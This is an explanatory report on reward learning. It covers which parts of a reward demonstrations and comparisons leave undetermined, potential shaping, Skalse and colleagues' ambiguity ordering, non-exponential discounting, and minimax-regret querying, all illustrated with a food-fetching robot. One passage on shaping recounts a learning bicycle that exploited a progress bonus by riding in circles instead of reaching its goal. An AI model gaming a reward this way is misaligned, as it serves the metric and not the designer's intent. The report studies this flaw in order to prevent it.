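# Identifying Only the Decision-Relevant Part of a Learned Reward

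## What a learned reward is and why data leave it undetermined

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a system infers a reward function from what people do or prefer. This function gives each state, action or transition a number that expresses how good it is, and an agent can then plan or train to collect as much reward as possible. People use this approach because few tasks come with a ready-made reward. Chess does (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs have reached superhuman strength by maximising it in games against themselves. Nobody has a comparable formula for scrambling an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take from earlier work on human feedback. The largest published application they know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google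 Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists also infer preferences from choices, but mostly to make predictions. One group estimated what Danish car buyers want under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed how the same buyers would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

A reward learner almost never ends up with one reward function, because many functions fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind may not separate them. Often this does no harm, because all the functions that fit lead to the same behaviour. Sometimes they lead to different behaviour, and then the agent has to guess or ask. Research on the problem tries to tell these cases apart. It studies which facts about a reward a given job requires, how to ask people about only those facts, and how to act while the rest stays unknown.

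### Policies, return and regret

The standard model of an agent making decisions over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the environment dynamics $P$ (the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another), a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

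$$M = (S, A, P, \mu_0, r, \gamma).$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on the history before them. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, in general by giving each action a probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

The return of a policy is the discounted reward that it earns on average. With a reward that depends only on the state, which keeps the notation short, it is

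$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\Big].$$

One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. The visit frequencies of a policy measure how often, with discounting, it can expect to reach each state:

$$f^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Return is simply the product of these frequencies with the rewards. At time $t$ the agent expects a reward of $\sum_s \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)\, r(s)$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add up over all times, and collect the terms that belong to each state: what multiplies $r(s)$ is exactly $f^\pi(s)$. So

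$$G(\pi) = \sum_s f^\pi(s)\, r(s) = \langle f^\pi, r\rangle.$$

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) write the return in this form in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do the same for state-action pairs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, and multiply the frequencies by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to one. This rescales every return by the same factor, so it does not change how policies compare.

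The product separates the frequencies, which depend on the environment and the policy, from the rewards, which depend on what people want. An agent with a good simulator can compute $f^\pi$ for any policy before asking people what they want.

Regret is the value lost by following a policy $\pi$ instead of the best one, $\pi^*$, under the true reward:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = G(\pi^*) - G(\pi) = \langle f^{\pi^*} - f^{\pi},\, r\rangle.$$

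If both policies visit a state equally often, its entry in the difference is zero, so its reward does not affect the comparison, however large it is.

### A robot that collects food

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world, and this report uses the same example throughout, with numbers added. A robot fetches food for a person. It has four moves and cannot pass through walls. More food is always better, but the robot does not know the person's tastes, though it can ask about them. Only two routes are worth considering. Route 1 collects the cherry and the apple, route 2 collects the cherry and the corn, and the pear is out of reach. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting.

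| Item | True value (unknown to the robot) | Visits on route 1 | Visits on route 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Corn | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Pear | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Route 1 returns 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 and route 2 returns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Multiplying the last column by the values gives the gap directly:

$$G(\text{route 1}) - G(\text{route 2}) = r(\text{apple}) - r(\text{corn}) = 0.2.$$

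The values of the cherry and the pear don't affect which route is better, because the robot gets the cherry either way and never gets the pear. The robot needs only the difference between the values of the apple and the corn. The sign of that difference determines which route to take, and its size is the regret of taking the other one. In this example, the difference is the decision-relevant part of the reward, meaning the part that can change which policy the agent should choose.

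The accuracy of a reward estimate is a poor guide to how well the robot will choose. Suppose one learner estimates cherry at 4, apple at 2.2, corn at 2 and pear at 0.1. Every number is badly wrong, yet the robot takes route 1, with zero regret. A second learner gets cherry and pear exactly right and estimates apple at 0.59 and corn at 0.61, each off by only 0.11. Its robot takes route 2, with a regret of 0.2. Lindner and colleagues designed their method for choosing queries, the questions a learner asks a person about the reward, around this mismatch between accuracy and regret.

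### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Most reward learning uses one of two kinds of data: demonstrations or comparisons. In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and the learner looks for a reward that would explain the performance. This is inverse reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first characterises all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. In a comparison, a person looks at two behaviours and picks the better one.

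Either way, what the learner obtains is a feasible set, meaning all reward functions that fit the data and assumptions at hand. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write such a set down for each type of feedback. If an expert with policy $\pi_E$ behaves optimally, the set is

$$\{\, r : G_r(\pi_E) = \max_\pi G_r(\pi) \,\},$$

where the subscript marks the reward used to compute the return. If a person judges behaviour $\omega_2$ at least as good as $\omega_1$, it is $\{ r : G_r(\omega_1) \le G_r(\omega_2)\}$. With several pieces of feedback the learner keeps only the rewards that lie in all the sets, so extra feedback can shrink the feasible set and never enlarge it.

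Suppose the person fetches the food herself and takes route 1. The robot can conclude only that the apple is worth at least as much as the corn. The cherry and pear could still have any positive values, and the apple and corn could be tied, in which case the robot would have no reason to copy her. Kim and colleagues point to the extreme case, a reward that is the same for every state and action. It makes all policies equally good, including the expert's, so it belongs to the feasible set of any optimal expert. A reward can therefore fit the data and still give no basis for choosing a policy.

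Real people are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency can help the learner. A common model has the expert choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its long-run value, so the frequencies of her choices reveal how much better one action is than another. But Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents the proof that such behaviour still fixes the reward only up to a term built from a score for each state, "regardless of how rich the data is". Behaviour shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much is the prospect of what comes next. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is also free to vary wherever the expert goes with probability zero, such as at the pear in the food world.

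Comparisons have gaps of their own. The usual model is that of Bradley and Terry, in which a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Predicted preferences depend only on the difference between two items' scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* According to *ResponseRank* (2025), learned scores are also comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. For example, if someone has only compared poems with other poems, their judgments don't show how they would rank a poem against a recipe.

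In the food world, a person who follows this model prefers route 1 to route 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or about 55 per cent. Her answers reveal the gap of 0.2 if she is asked often enough. They do not determine the rewards for the cherry and the pear, or the overall level of the rewards for apple and corn, but they contain everything the robot needs to make its choice.

All this assumes that the model of the person is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) warn in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that human demonstrations rarely match the standard models exactly. When they do not, the true reward may lie outside the feasible set, which is a worse problem than having too many candidates inside it.

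### Potential shaping

The state-score term in Kang's result is the oldest and best-understood ambiguity in the field. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a score, or potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the discounted potential of the state entered minus the potential of the state left:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The reason is visible along any single path through the states. The added terms come to

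$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential after the first enters twice with opposite signs, once when the agent arrives in the state and once when it leaves. (With bounded potentials and $\gamma < 1$, nothing remains at the far end.) The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return moves by the same amount. It follows that shaping preserves regret as well as the optimum.

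Ng and colleagues were interested in speeding up training, which designers often try to do by adding small bonuses for progress. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 on reaching a goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. This happened in practice when an early learning system with such a bonus rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The solution is to assign potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to positions along the path and make the bonus for each move equal to the change in potential. A forward move still earns 2, but a move back now loses 4, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without any bonus.

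The theorem lets a designer add hints, but it also limits what can be inferred about a reward from behaviour. The shaped and unshaped rewards have the same optimal policies, so observing an optimal policy cannot tell them apart. Econometricians usually choose between such rewards by convention, declaring the reward of one action in each state to be known. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. Kang shows that a unique reward then follows from the expert's choice probabilities, the dynamics and the discount factor. But the reward is unique because of the convention, and the data still do not determine the potential.

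Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive constant may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Raising the pear's value from 1.5 to 100 is not potential shaping, because it could change the best route in a world without walls, but it doesn't change the best route in the robot's actual world. So once the learner knows the environment, a much wider range of errors is harmless than the 1999 theorem allows in general.

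### The whole reward, or only what changes the decision?

A learner may need to recover only the part of the reward that can alter what the agent does. Skalse and colleagues consider unique identification "often unnecessary", and they formally order data sources and uses by how much ambiguity each involves. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly replaces the goal of exact recovery, which is sometimes impossible from the observed play, with that of finding a reward that induces approximately the same best responses. But much of the original appeal of learning a reward was that it offers "a succinct and transferable representation of the preferences of an agent", a phrase Lazzati and Metelli quote, and the Danish tax study depends on that kind of transfer.

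One view is that the robot should not ask about the pear, because the question takes the person's time and cannot change where the robot goes. On the other hand, walls can move. If the pear comes within reach, a robot that has learned only that apples beat corn will have no basis for choosing it, even though the pear alone is worth more than everything the robot collects on route 1.

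## Which ambiguities each use of the reward can tolerate

Whether the robot needs the pear's value depends on how it will use the reward it learns. It doesn't need that value to choose between its two routes, but it does need it to advise a grocer on what this person would buy. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether a use of a learned reward can do without such missing information, and they apply it to most kinds of data that reward learners collect and to the main things that people compute from a learned reward.

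### Data sources and uses as functions

A data source is a function $f$ that assigns to each possible reward function, for some given states and actions, the data it would generate. If the source is an expert's demonstrations, $f(r)$ is the policy that an expert with reward $r$ would follow. If it is a person's comparisons, $f(r)$ is her preference, or the probability of her preference, for every pair of behaviours. The learner observes $f(r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. With unlimited data it will settle on some $\hat r$ with $f(\hat r) = f(r^*)$, but it cannot use the data to choose among such rewards. So $f$ sorts all rewards into groups by the data they generate, and the feasible set is the group that contains $r^*$.

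A use is a function too. For the robot, $g(r)$ is the best route under $r$. For someone who has to evaluate several robots, it might be a ranking of their policies. Learning $\hat r$ instead of $r^*$ does no harm if $g(\hat r) = g(r^*)$. Nobody knows in advance which reward is true or which member of its group the learner will settle on, so the use is safe only if $g$ gives a single result within every group. Hence the definition: $g$ tolerates the ambiguity of $f$ exactly when

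$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2) \quad \text{for all } r_1, r_2.$$

In the food world, if a person always takes the better route, the robot can learn which route to choose, but it can't predict how often she would pick route 1 in a noisy Bradley–Terry comparison. She would always take route 1 whether the reward gap between apple and corn were 0.2 or 2, but in noisy comparisons she would pick it 55 per cent of the time with a gap of 0.2 and 88 per cent with a gap of 2. Noisy comparisons reveal the size of the gap, so they are enough both to choose a route and to predict her choices.

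When the condition holds, Skalse and colleagues write $f \le g$ and call $f$ "no more ambiguous than" $g$. Data sources and uses are functions on the same set of rewards, so the relation can also compare two data sources. If $f \le g$ but not $g \le f$, data from $f$ reveal strictly more about the reward than data from $g$. The order is partial because each of two sources may reveal something that the other doesn't. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. In a single environment, though, most common sources leave much the same ambiguity, which limits the gain from combining them.

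If we can compute $g(r)$ from $f(r)$ alone, so that $g(r) = h(f(r))$ for some function $h$, then $f \le g$, because $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$ implies $g(r_1) = g(r_2)$. Anything computed from an object therefore has all of that object's ambiguity, and may have more. If a table of action values is too ambiguous for some job, then so is every policy derived from it, and so are all demonstrations of those policies. A better learning algorithm cannot remove this ambiguity, because the missing information is not in the data.

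### The catalogue of harmless changes

A group usually contains infinitely many rewards, so Skalse and colleagues describe it by the changes one can make to a reward without leaving the group. They let the reward $r(s,a,s')$ depend on the whole transition, which consists of the state left, the action and the state entered.

The first such change is the potential shaping that Ng and colleagues studied. With some data sources, it goes undetected only if all starting states have the same potential. Otherwise, a person's comparison of a trip from the kitchen with a trip from the garden would reveal it, because shaping shifts each trip's return by an amount that depends on its starting point.

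Successor-state redistribution changes how a reward varies with the outcome of an action but keeps its average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_2(s,a,s')\big] \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Suppose the robot shakes a tree, and an apple falls half the time. A reward of 1 for an apple and 0 for nothing averages 0.5, and so does a reward of 3 for an apple and −2 for nothing. A planner that maximises expected return treats the two rewards alike, but a risk-averse planner would not. This ambiguity exists only if the reward can depend on the outcome, so it disappears when the designer allows only rewards of the form $r(s,a)$.

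Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a constant, $r_2 = c\,r_1$ with $c > 0$. A zero-preserving monotonic transformation is more general and can change single-step rewards in any way that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero. For example, it can turn rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1 into 0, 0.7 and 1.

Masking replaces the reward on some set of transitions with arbitrary numbers. The set may contain impossible transitions, which the dynamics rule out, such as a step through a wall. It may also contain all unreachable transitions, which no path from a starting state includes. For example, a robot placed beside the pear could pick it up, but the walls keep the robot from getting there.

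An optimality-preserving transformation is any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Formally, $r_2$ results from $r_1$ by such a change if there is a function $\Psi$ that assigns a number to each state and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action under $r_1$. The condition is less strange than it looks. It makes $\Psi(s)$ equal to the best that any action can achieve in $s$, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted $\Psi$ of the next state. That is the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so $\Psi(s)$ must be the return that an optimal agent with reward $r_2$ can expect from $s$. The actions that achieve it are then the optimal ones for both rewards. The condition doubles as a recipe. Choose any $\Psi$ at all, set the rewards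 of the optimal actions so that both sides are equal, and make the other actions worse by any amount. Shaping, redistribution, positive scaling and masks of impossible transitions are all special cases.

### What each source reveals and each use needs

The table gives the results for one fixed environment. "Yes" means that every change of that kind leaves the row's object unchanged, and "equal starts" means that shaping leaves it unchanged if all starting states have the same potential. A trajectory is a complete course of behaviour from a starting state. A fragment is any part of a trajectory, including a single step or no steps. All rows come from Skalse and colleagues except the ordering of all policies, which Skalse and Abate added later for environments where the agent can reach every state.

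| Object | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Positive scaling | Any optimality-preserving change | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-function | no | yes | no | no | impossible |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy | yes | yes | no | no | impossible |
| Ordering of all policies | yes | yes | yes | no | impossible |
| Set of optimal policies | yes | yes | yes | yes | impossible |
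| Noisy comparisons of fragments | no | no | no | no | impossible |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | equal starts | no | no | no | unreachable |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | no | no | yes | no | impossible |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | equal starts | unresolved | yes | unresolved | unreachable |
| Preferences over lotteries of trajectories | equal starts | no | yes | no | unreachable |

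The optimal Q-function gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. Shaping changes the Q-function by lowering $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action. A Boltzmann-rational person, the noisy expert of Kang's proof, chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Shaping multiplies each of these weights by $e^{-\beta\Phi(s)}$, which cancels when the weights are turned into probabilities. Her behaviour therefore leaves the same ambiguities in the reward as the Q-function does, plus shaping. The maximum-entropy policy, which maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly, is generally a different policy, but it leaves exactly the same ambiguities as her behaviour.

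Noisy behaviour reveals more about the reward than optimal behaviour does, provided the noise depends on the reward. An optimal expert acts the same whether her reward is $r$ or $2r$, but a Boltzmann-rational expert makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so an observer can infer the scale of her reward from how often she makes them. If she made a mistake one time in ten regardless of the stakes, the observer would learn only which actions she thinks best.

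The row for optimal policies depends on the assumption that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time, so the learner can treat any action she never takes as worse. Without this assumption, constant rewards again fit any behaviour, and the data no longer guarantee a good policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be strong but think that violating it does little harm. If the expert never takes one of two equally good actions, the learner will conclude that it is worse, but a robot that avoids it loses nothing.

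Noisy comparisons of fragments leave almost nothing open. The person can compare a single step with doing nothing, whose return is zero, and if she prefers the step with probability $p$, then

$$r(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers an apple to nothing 66.8 per cent of the time values the apple at 0.7. Comparing the robot's two whole routes could not determine that value, so the choice of questions matters as much as the kind of feedback.

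Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show a problem with asking people to compare only segments of equal length, as many systems do. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes none of the predicted answers, so the constant can't be learned from these comparisons. But in a task that can end sooner or later, the constant can reverse which behaviour is best. A robot that loses 1 point per step hurries to its destination, while one that gains 1 point per step avoids arriving for as long as it can.

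Readers can use the table to check whether a data source is good enough for a use by comparing the source's row with the use's row. The source is good enough if every change to the reward that leaves its data the same also leaves the result of the use the same. Skalse and colleagues find that labelled returns, noisy comparisons and demonstrations of all three standard kinds suffice for computing an optimal policy, as long as the agent will act in the same environment. But someone who wants to weigh the robot's errand against the price of a taxi also needs the scale of the reward, which optimal behaviour does not reveal.

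### Comparisons without mistakes

Noiseless comparisons are the exception. Even infinitely many answers from a person who never misjudges a comparison can fail to identify the optimal policy.

Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, $x$ and 1. The agent can take $x$ for sure, or toss a fair coin that yields 0 or 1, worth 0.5 on average. The person compares outcomes and always picks the better one.

| | $x = 0.3$ | $x = 0.7$ |
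|---|---|---|
| Order of the outcomes | 0 < $x$ < 1 | 0 < $x$ < 1 |
| Value of the sure outcome | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Value of the coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best choice | toss the coin | take $x$ |
| Regret of the other choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All her answers are the same in both columns, but the best choice differs. In the definition's terms, $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$ but $g(r_1) \ne g(r_2)$, so the use does not tolerate the ambiguity. Knox and colleagues prove the same failure with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, though in both cases the person ranks winning above safety and safety above losing.

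Economists call this the distinction between ordinal and cardinal utility. Ordinal information gives the order of outcomes. To choose among gambles, an agent also needs cardinal information, which gives the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes.

The most direct way to get the missing information is to ask the person about the gamble. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern from the 1940s, preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories, determine the return of every trajectory up to a positive factor and a constant. In the example, if the person answers without error, it is enough to ask whether they would rather have $x$ or the coin toss.

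If the person's answers are noisy, the learner can also distinguish $x = 0.3$ from $x = 0.7$ by counting her mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she prefers $x$ to 0 about 57 per cent of the time in the first case and 67 per cent in the second. Telling them apart with 95 per cent reliability would take nearly 300 independent answers to the same question, and a real person's answers would not be independent because she would remember what she said the first time.

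If the environment lets the agent collect $x$ twice, the person can compare two helpings of $x$ with one outcome worth 1. Two helpings are worth 0.6 in one case and 1.4 in the other, so even a noiseless answer separates the cases. This is why the table has no definite entry for monotonic changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of fragments never determine the reward's scale, and that the remaining ambiguity is at most zero-preserving monotonic transformations and masks of impossible transitions. Where the ambiguity falls between these limits depends on which sums of rewards the environment lets people compare.

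Knox and colleagues model people as judging a segment by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it departs from the best possible decisions, rather than by the sum of its rewards. A person who judges this way, even without noise, ranks both results of the risky action above safety if the risk is worth taking, and below it if not. Her answers then identify the optimal policies in every environment. Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from crowdworkers in a grid world about deliveries, and the regret model predicted them better than the usual one. But the model depends on people recognising optimal behaviour. The learner gets the right answer about the gamble because the person has already worked it out, and she will do that less reliably in domains she knows less well.

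### Ranking every policy

If a planner always finds the best policy, the learned reward only has to rank that policy first. But few algorithms can guarantee this in large problems, and training often stops at a policy that is good but not the best. The learned reward's ranking of the other policies then matters too.

If the robot has a third route, which collects the cherry and a radish worth 0.2, the true returns of routes 1, 2 and 3 are 1.3, 1.1 and 0.8. A learner that estimates corn at 0.1 and radish at 0.6, with the rest correct, computes returns of 1.3, 0.7 and 1.2. It still ranks route 1 first, so a perfect planner would incur no regret. A planner that overlooks route 1 will take route 3, with a regret of 0.5, when route 2 would have had a regret of only 0.2.

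For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, though their paper leaves open which changes to the reward do so. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order if and only if you can turn one into the other through potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and positive scaling.

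Geometrically, the difference in return between two policies is the inner product of the reward with the difference between their visit frequencies. Shaping and redistribution can produce exactly those changes to a reward that add the same amount to every policy's return, which leaves these differences unchanged. Once that part of each reward is removed, what remains can be treated as a vector. Two rewards rank all policies alike when their vectors point in the same direction, and scaling accounts for any difference in length. Two rewards can share their optimal policies even when their vectors point in quite different directions.

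Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrange the main objects in a single chain:

$$\text{reward} \to \text{Q-function} \to \text{noisy policy} \to \text{ordering of policies} \to \text{optimal policies}.$$

Each object determines everything to its right and, in general, nothing to its left. "Noisy policy" here covers both the Boltzmann-rational and the maximum-entropy kind. Demonstrations by either kind of expert therefore reveal the whole ranking, while demonstrations by a perfect expert reveal it only in an environment with one state and two actions. This makes a perfect expert's demonstrations the wrong data for learning a reward that an imperfect planner will use.

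### Demonstrators who discount differently

All these results assume that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, weighting a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. Much work in the behavioural sciences suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights of the form $1/(1+kt)$, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study what such people's demonstrations reveal about their reward.

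Their example is a gym. A membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. The person can also go home at the start, or after buying the membership, for a reward of 0. With $k = 1$ the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Seen from the start, the full plan is worth

$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so buying the membership and exercising looks best. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, and she would rather go home. Her preferences have reversed although nothing unexpected has happened. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

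Acting on her preferences could then reasonably mean three things. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it. Under exponential discounting, all three coincide with ordinary optimality.

Skalse and Abate add Boltzmann noise to each type's choices and examine which rewards fit the resulting behaviour. For the naïve and sophisticated types, the behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which subtracts the potential from the values that the type assigns to actions. This matches ordinary shaping only if the discounting is exponential. Otherwise, the rewards that fit the behaviour no longer share the same optimal policies for an agent that discounts exponentially.

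The sophisticated gym-goer, for example, would behave the same way if exercising had a reward of $-1$ and brought her no later benefit. She would still find buying the membership worse than not buying it by exactly 1 and, once a member, exercising worse than going home by exactly 1. She would also make the same mistakes with the same probabilities, because these depend only on those differences. Data on her choices therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, but an agent acting on her behalf with $\gamma = 0.9$ should act differently under each. Under her actual reward, exercising is worth $-16 + 27 = 11$ once she is a member, and the whole plan is worth $-1 + 9.9 = 8.9$, so the agent should sign her up. Under the alternative reward, it should leave her at home.

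The problem also arises in ordinary environments. Skalse and Abate call a state controllable if the agent's choice of action can affect the chance of entering it next. They show that if an environment has at least one controllable state that doesn't end the episode, then for every true reward there is another that fits the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies, unless the demonstrator's discount for a one-step delay happens to equal $\gamma$. The result covers all three types and applies to tasks that end within a bounded number of steps. In endless tasks, hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so values may not be finite.

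How much this matters depends on how the reward is used. Any reward that fits her behaviour will, by definition, predict what she would do in the same gym. The problem arises when an agent is supposed to plan more consistently than she does. The theorem shows that if a designer wants an exponentially discounting agent to pursue her goals, observing her will generally not determine which policy the agent should follow. It doesn't address whether she would want exponential planning, which isn't obvious because her present and future selves disagree.

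### What the verdicts assume

The framework describes what a learner can know with unlimited data. Some of its conclusions depend heavily on that assumption, above all those that require inferring exact numbers from the frequency of mistakes. With small data sets, noiseless answers may well be more useful than noisy ones, even though the order ranks them lower.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the guarantee that learners based on either noisy model recover the true ordering of policies also assumes a correct model of the person.

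In practice the model of the person's behaviour is always somewhat wrong, so Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong it may be. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour still finds the right optimal policies if the person takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often, however she distributes the rest of her choices. A use that needs the full ranking of policies tolerates fewer errors, and the only harmless one is a wrong value of $\beta$, which just rescales the learned reward. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error in that assumption.

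If the learned reward must have exactly the right optimal policies, none of the standard models can tolerate a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate call this "quite surprising", because researchers tend to pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often cannot tell afterwards which one a demonstrator used.

The environment also has to stay fixed, since rewards that lead to the same decisions under one set of dynamics can lead to different decisions under another. For example, masking the pear's value is harmless only while the wall stands.

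Finally, the test gives only a yes-or-no result. Suppose the learner in the coin-toss example knows that $x$ lies between 0.499 and 0.501. The best choice is still undetermined, so the use does not tolerate the ambiguity, even though the wrong choice would lose at most 0.001. Multiplying all the rewards by a million leaves the result unchanged but raises the possible loss to 1,000. A designer deciding whether to deploy the agent or ask another question needs to know the size of that loss, so later work measures ambiguity by the regret it can cause.

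## Acting on an incomplete reward and asking what lowers worst-case regret

Suppose the robot has learned only that the apple is worth between 0.2 and 0.9 and the corn between 0.4 and 0.6. This fails the yes-or-no test because route 1 is better under some of the remaining rewards and route 2 is better under others. The robot still has to choose a route, so it can work out the most it could lose by taking each one, take the route with the smallest worst-case loss, and ask another question if that loss is still too large.

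### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested judging decisions by their worst-case regret in the 1950s, though he did not endorse the idea. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, applied it to one-off choices on behalf of a user whose preferences the system only partly knows. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to MDPs. Their definition has three steps. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the feasible set,

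$$\text{Regret}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} \langle f^{\pi'} - f^{\pi},\, r\rangle,$$

$$\text{MaxRegret}(\pi) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \text{Regret}(\pi, r),$$

$$\text{MinimaxRegret} = \min_{\pi} \text{MaxRegret}(\pi).$$

The first line is the regret of a policy if $r$ is the true reward. The second is the policy's worst-case regret, its largest regret under any reward in the feasible set. The third gives the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If that regret is 0.1, no policy can beat this one by more than 0.1 under any feasible reward.

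In the food world, only the gap between apple and corn matters, which lies between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Route 1's largest regret is 0.4, at the lower end, and route 2's is 0.5, at the upper end. A robot that must commit to one route therefore takes route 1, for a minimax regret of 0.4.

It can do better by tossing a weighted coin. If it takes route 1 with probability $q$, its expected regret is at most $0.4q$ when corn is better and at most $0.5(1-q)$ when apple is better. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at $q = 5/9$:

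$$0.4 \cdot \tfrac{5}{9} = 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{2}{9} \approx 0.22.$$

In general, if the gap lies between $-L$ and $U$, randomising lowers the minimax regret to $LU/(L+U)$. This bounds only the average regret over coin tosses. On any single trip, the person can still lose 0.4 or 0.5, depending on which route the robot takes.

Most earlier work on planning with uncertain MDPs used a different criterion, maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value:

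$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \langle f^\pi, r\rangle.$$

The apple on route 1 might be worth only 0.2, while the corn on route 2 is worth at least 0.4. Maximin therefore always chooses route 2, ignoring the chance that the apple is worth 0.9. Regan and Boutilier find maximin too conservative for this reason. The regret criterion penalizes a policy under a given reward only if some other policy would have done better under that same reward.

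### One question about the apple

The robot can now ask whether the apple is worth at least 0.55, the midpoint of the apple's interval. The table gives the minimax regret after each answer to this question and to some others the robot could ask instead.

| Question | Answer | Range of the gap | Best fixed route | With randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Apple at least 0.55? | yes | −0.05 to 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
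| Apple at least 0.55? | no | −0.40 to 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Corn at least 0.5? | yes | −0.40 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Corn at least 0.5? | no | −0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Anything about cherry or pear | either | −0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

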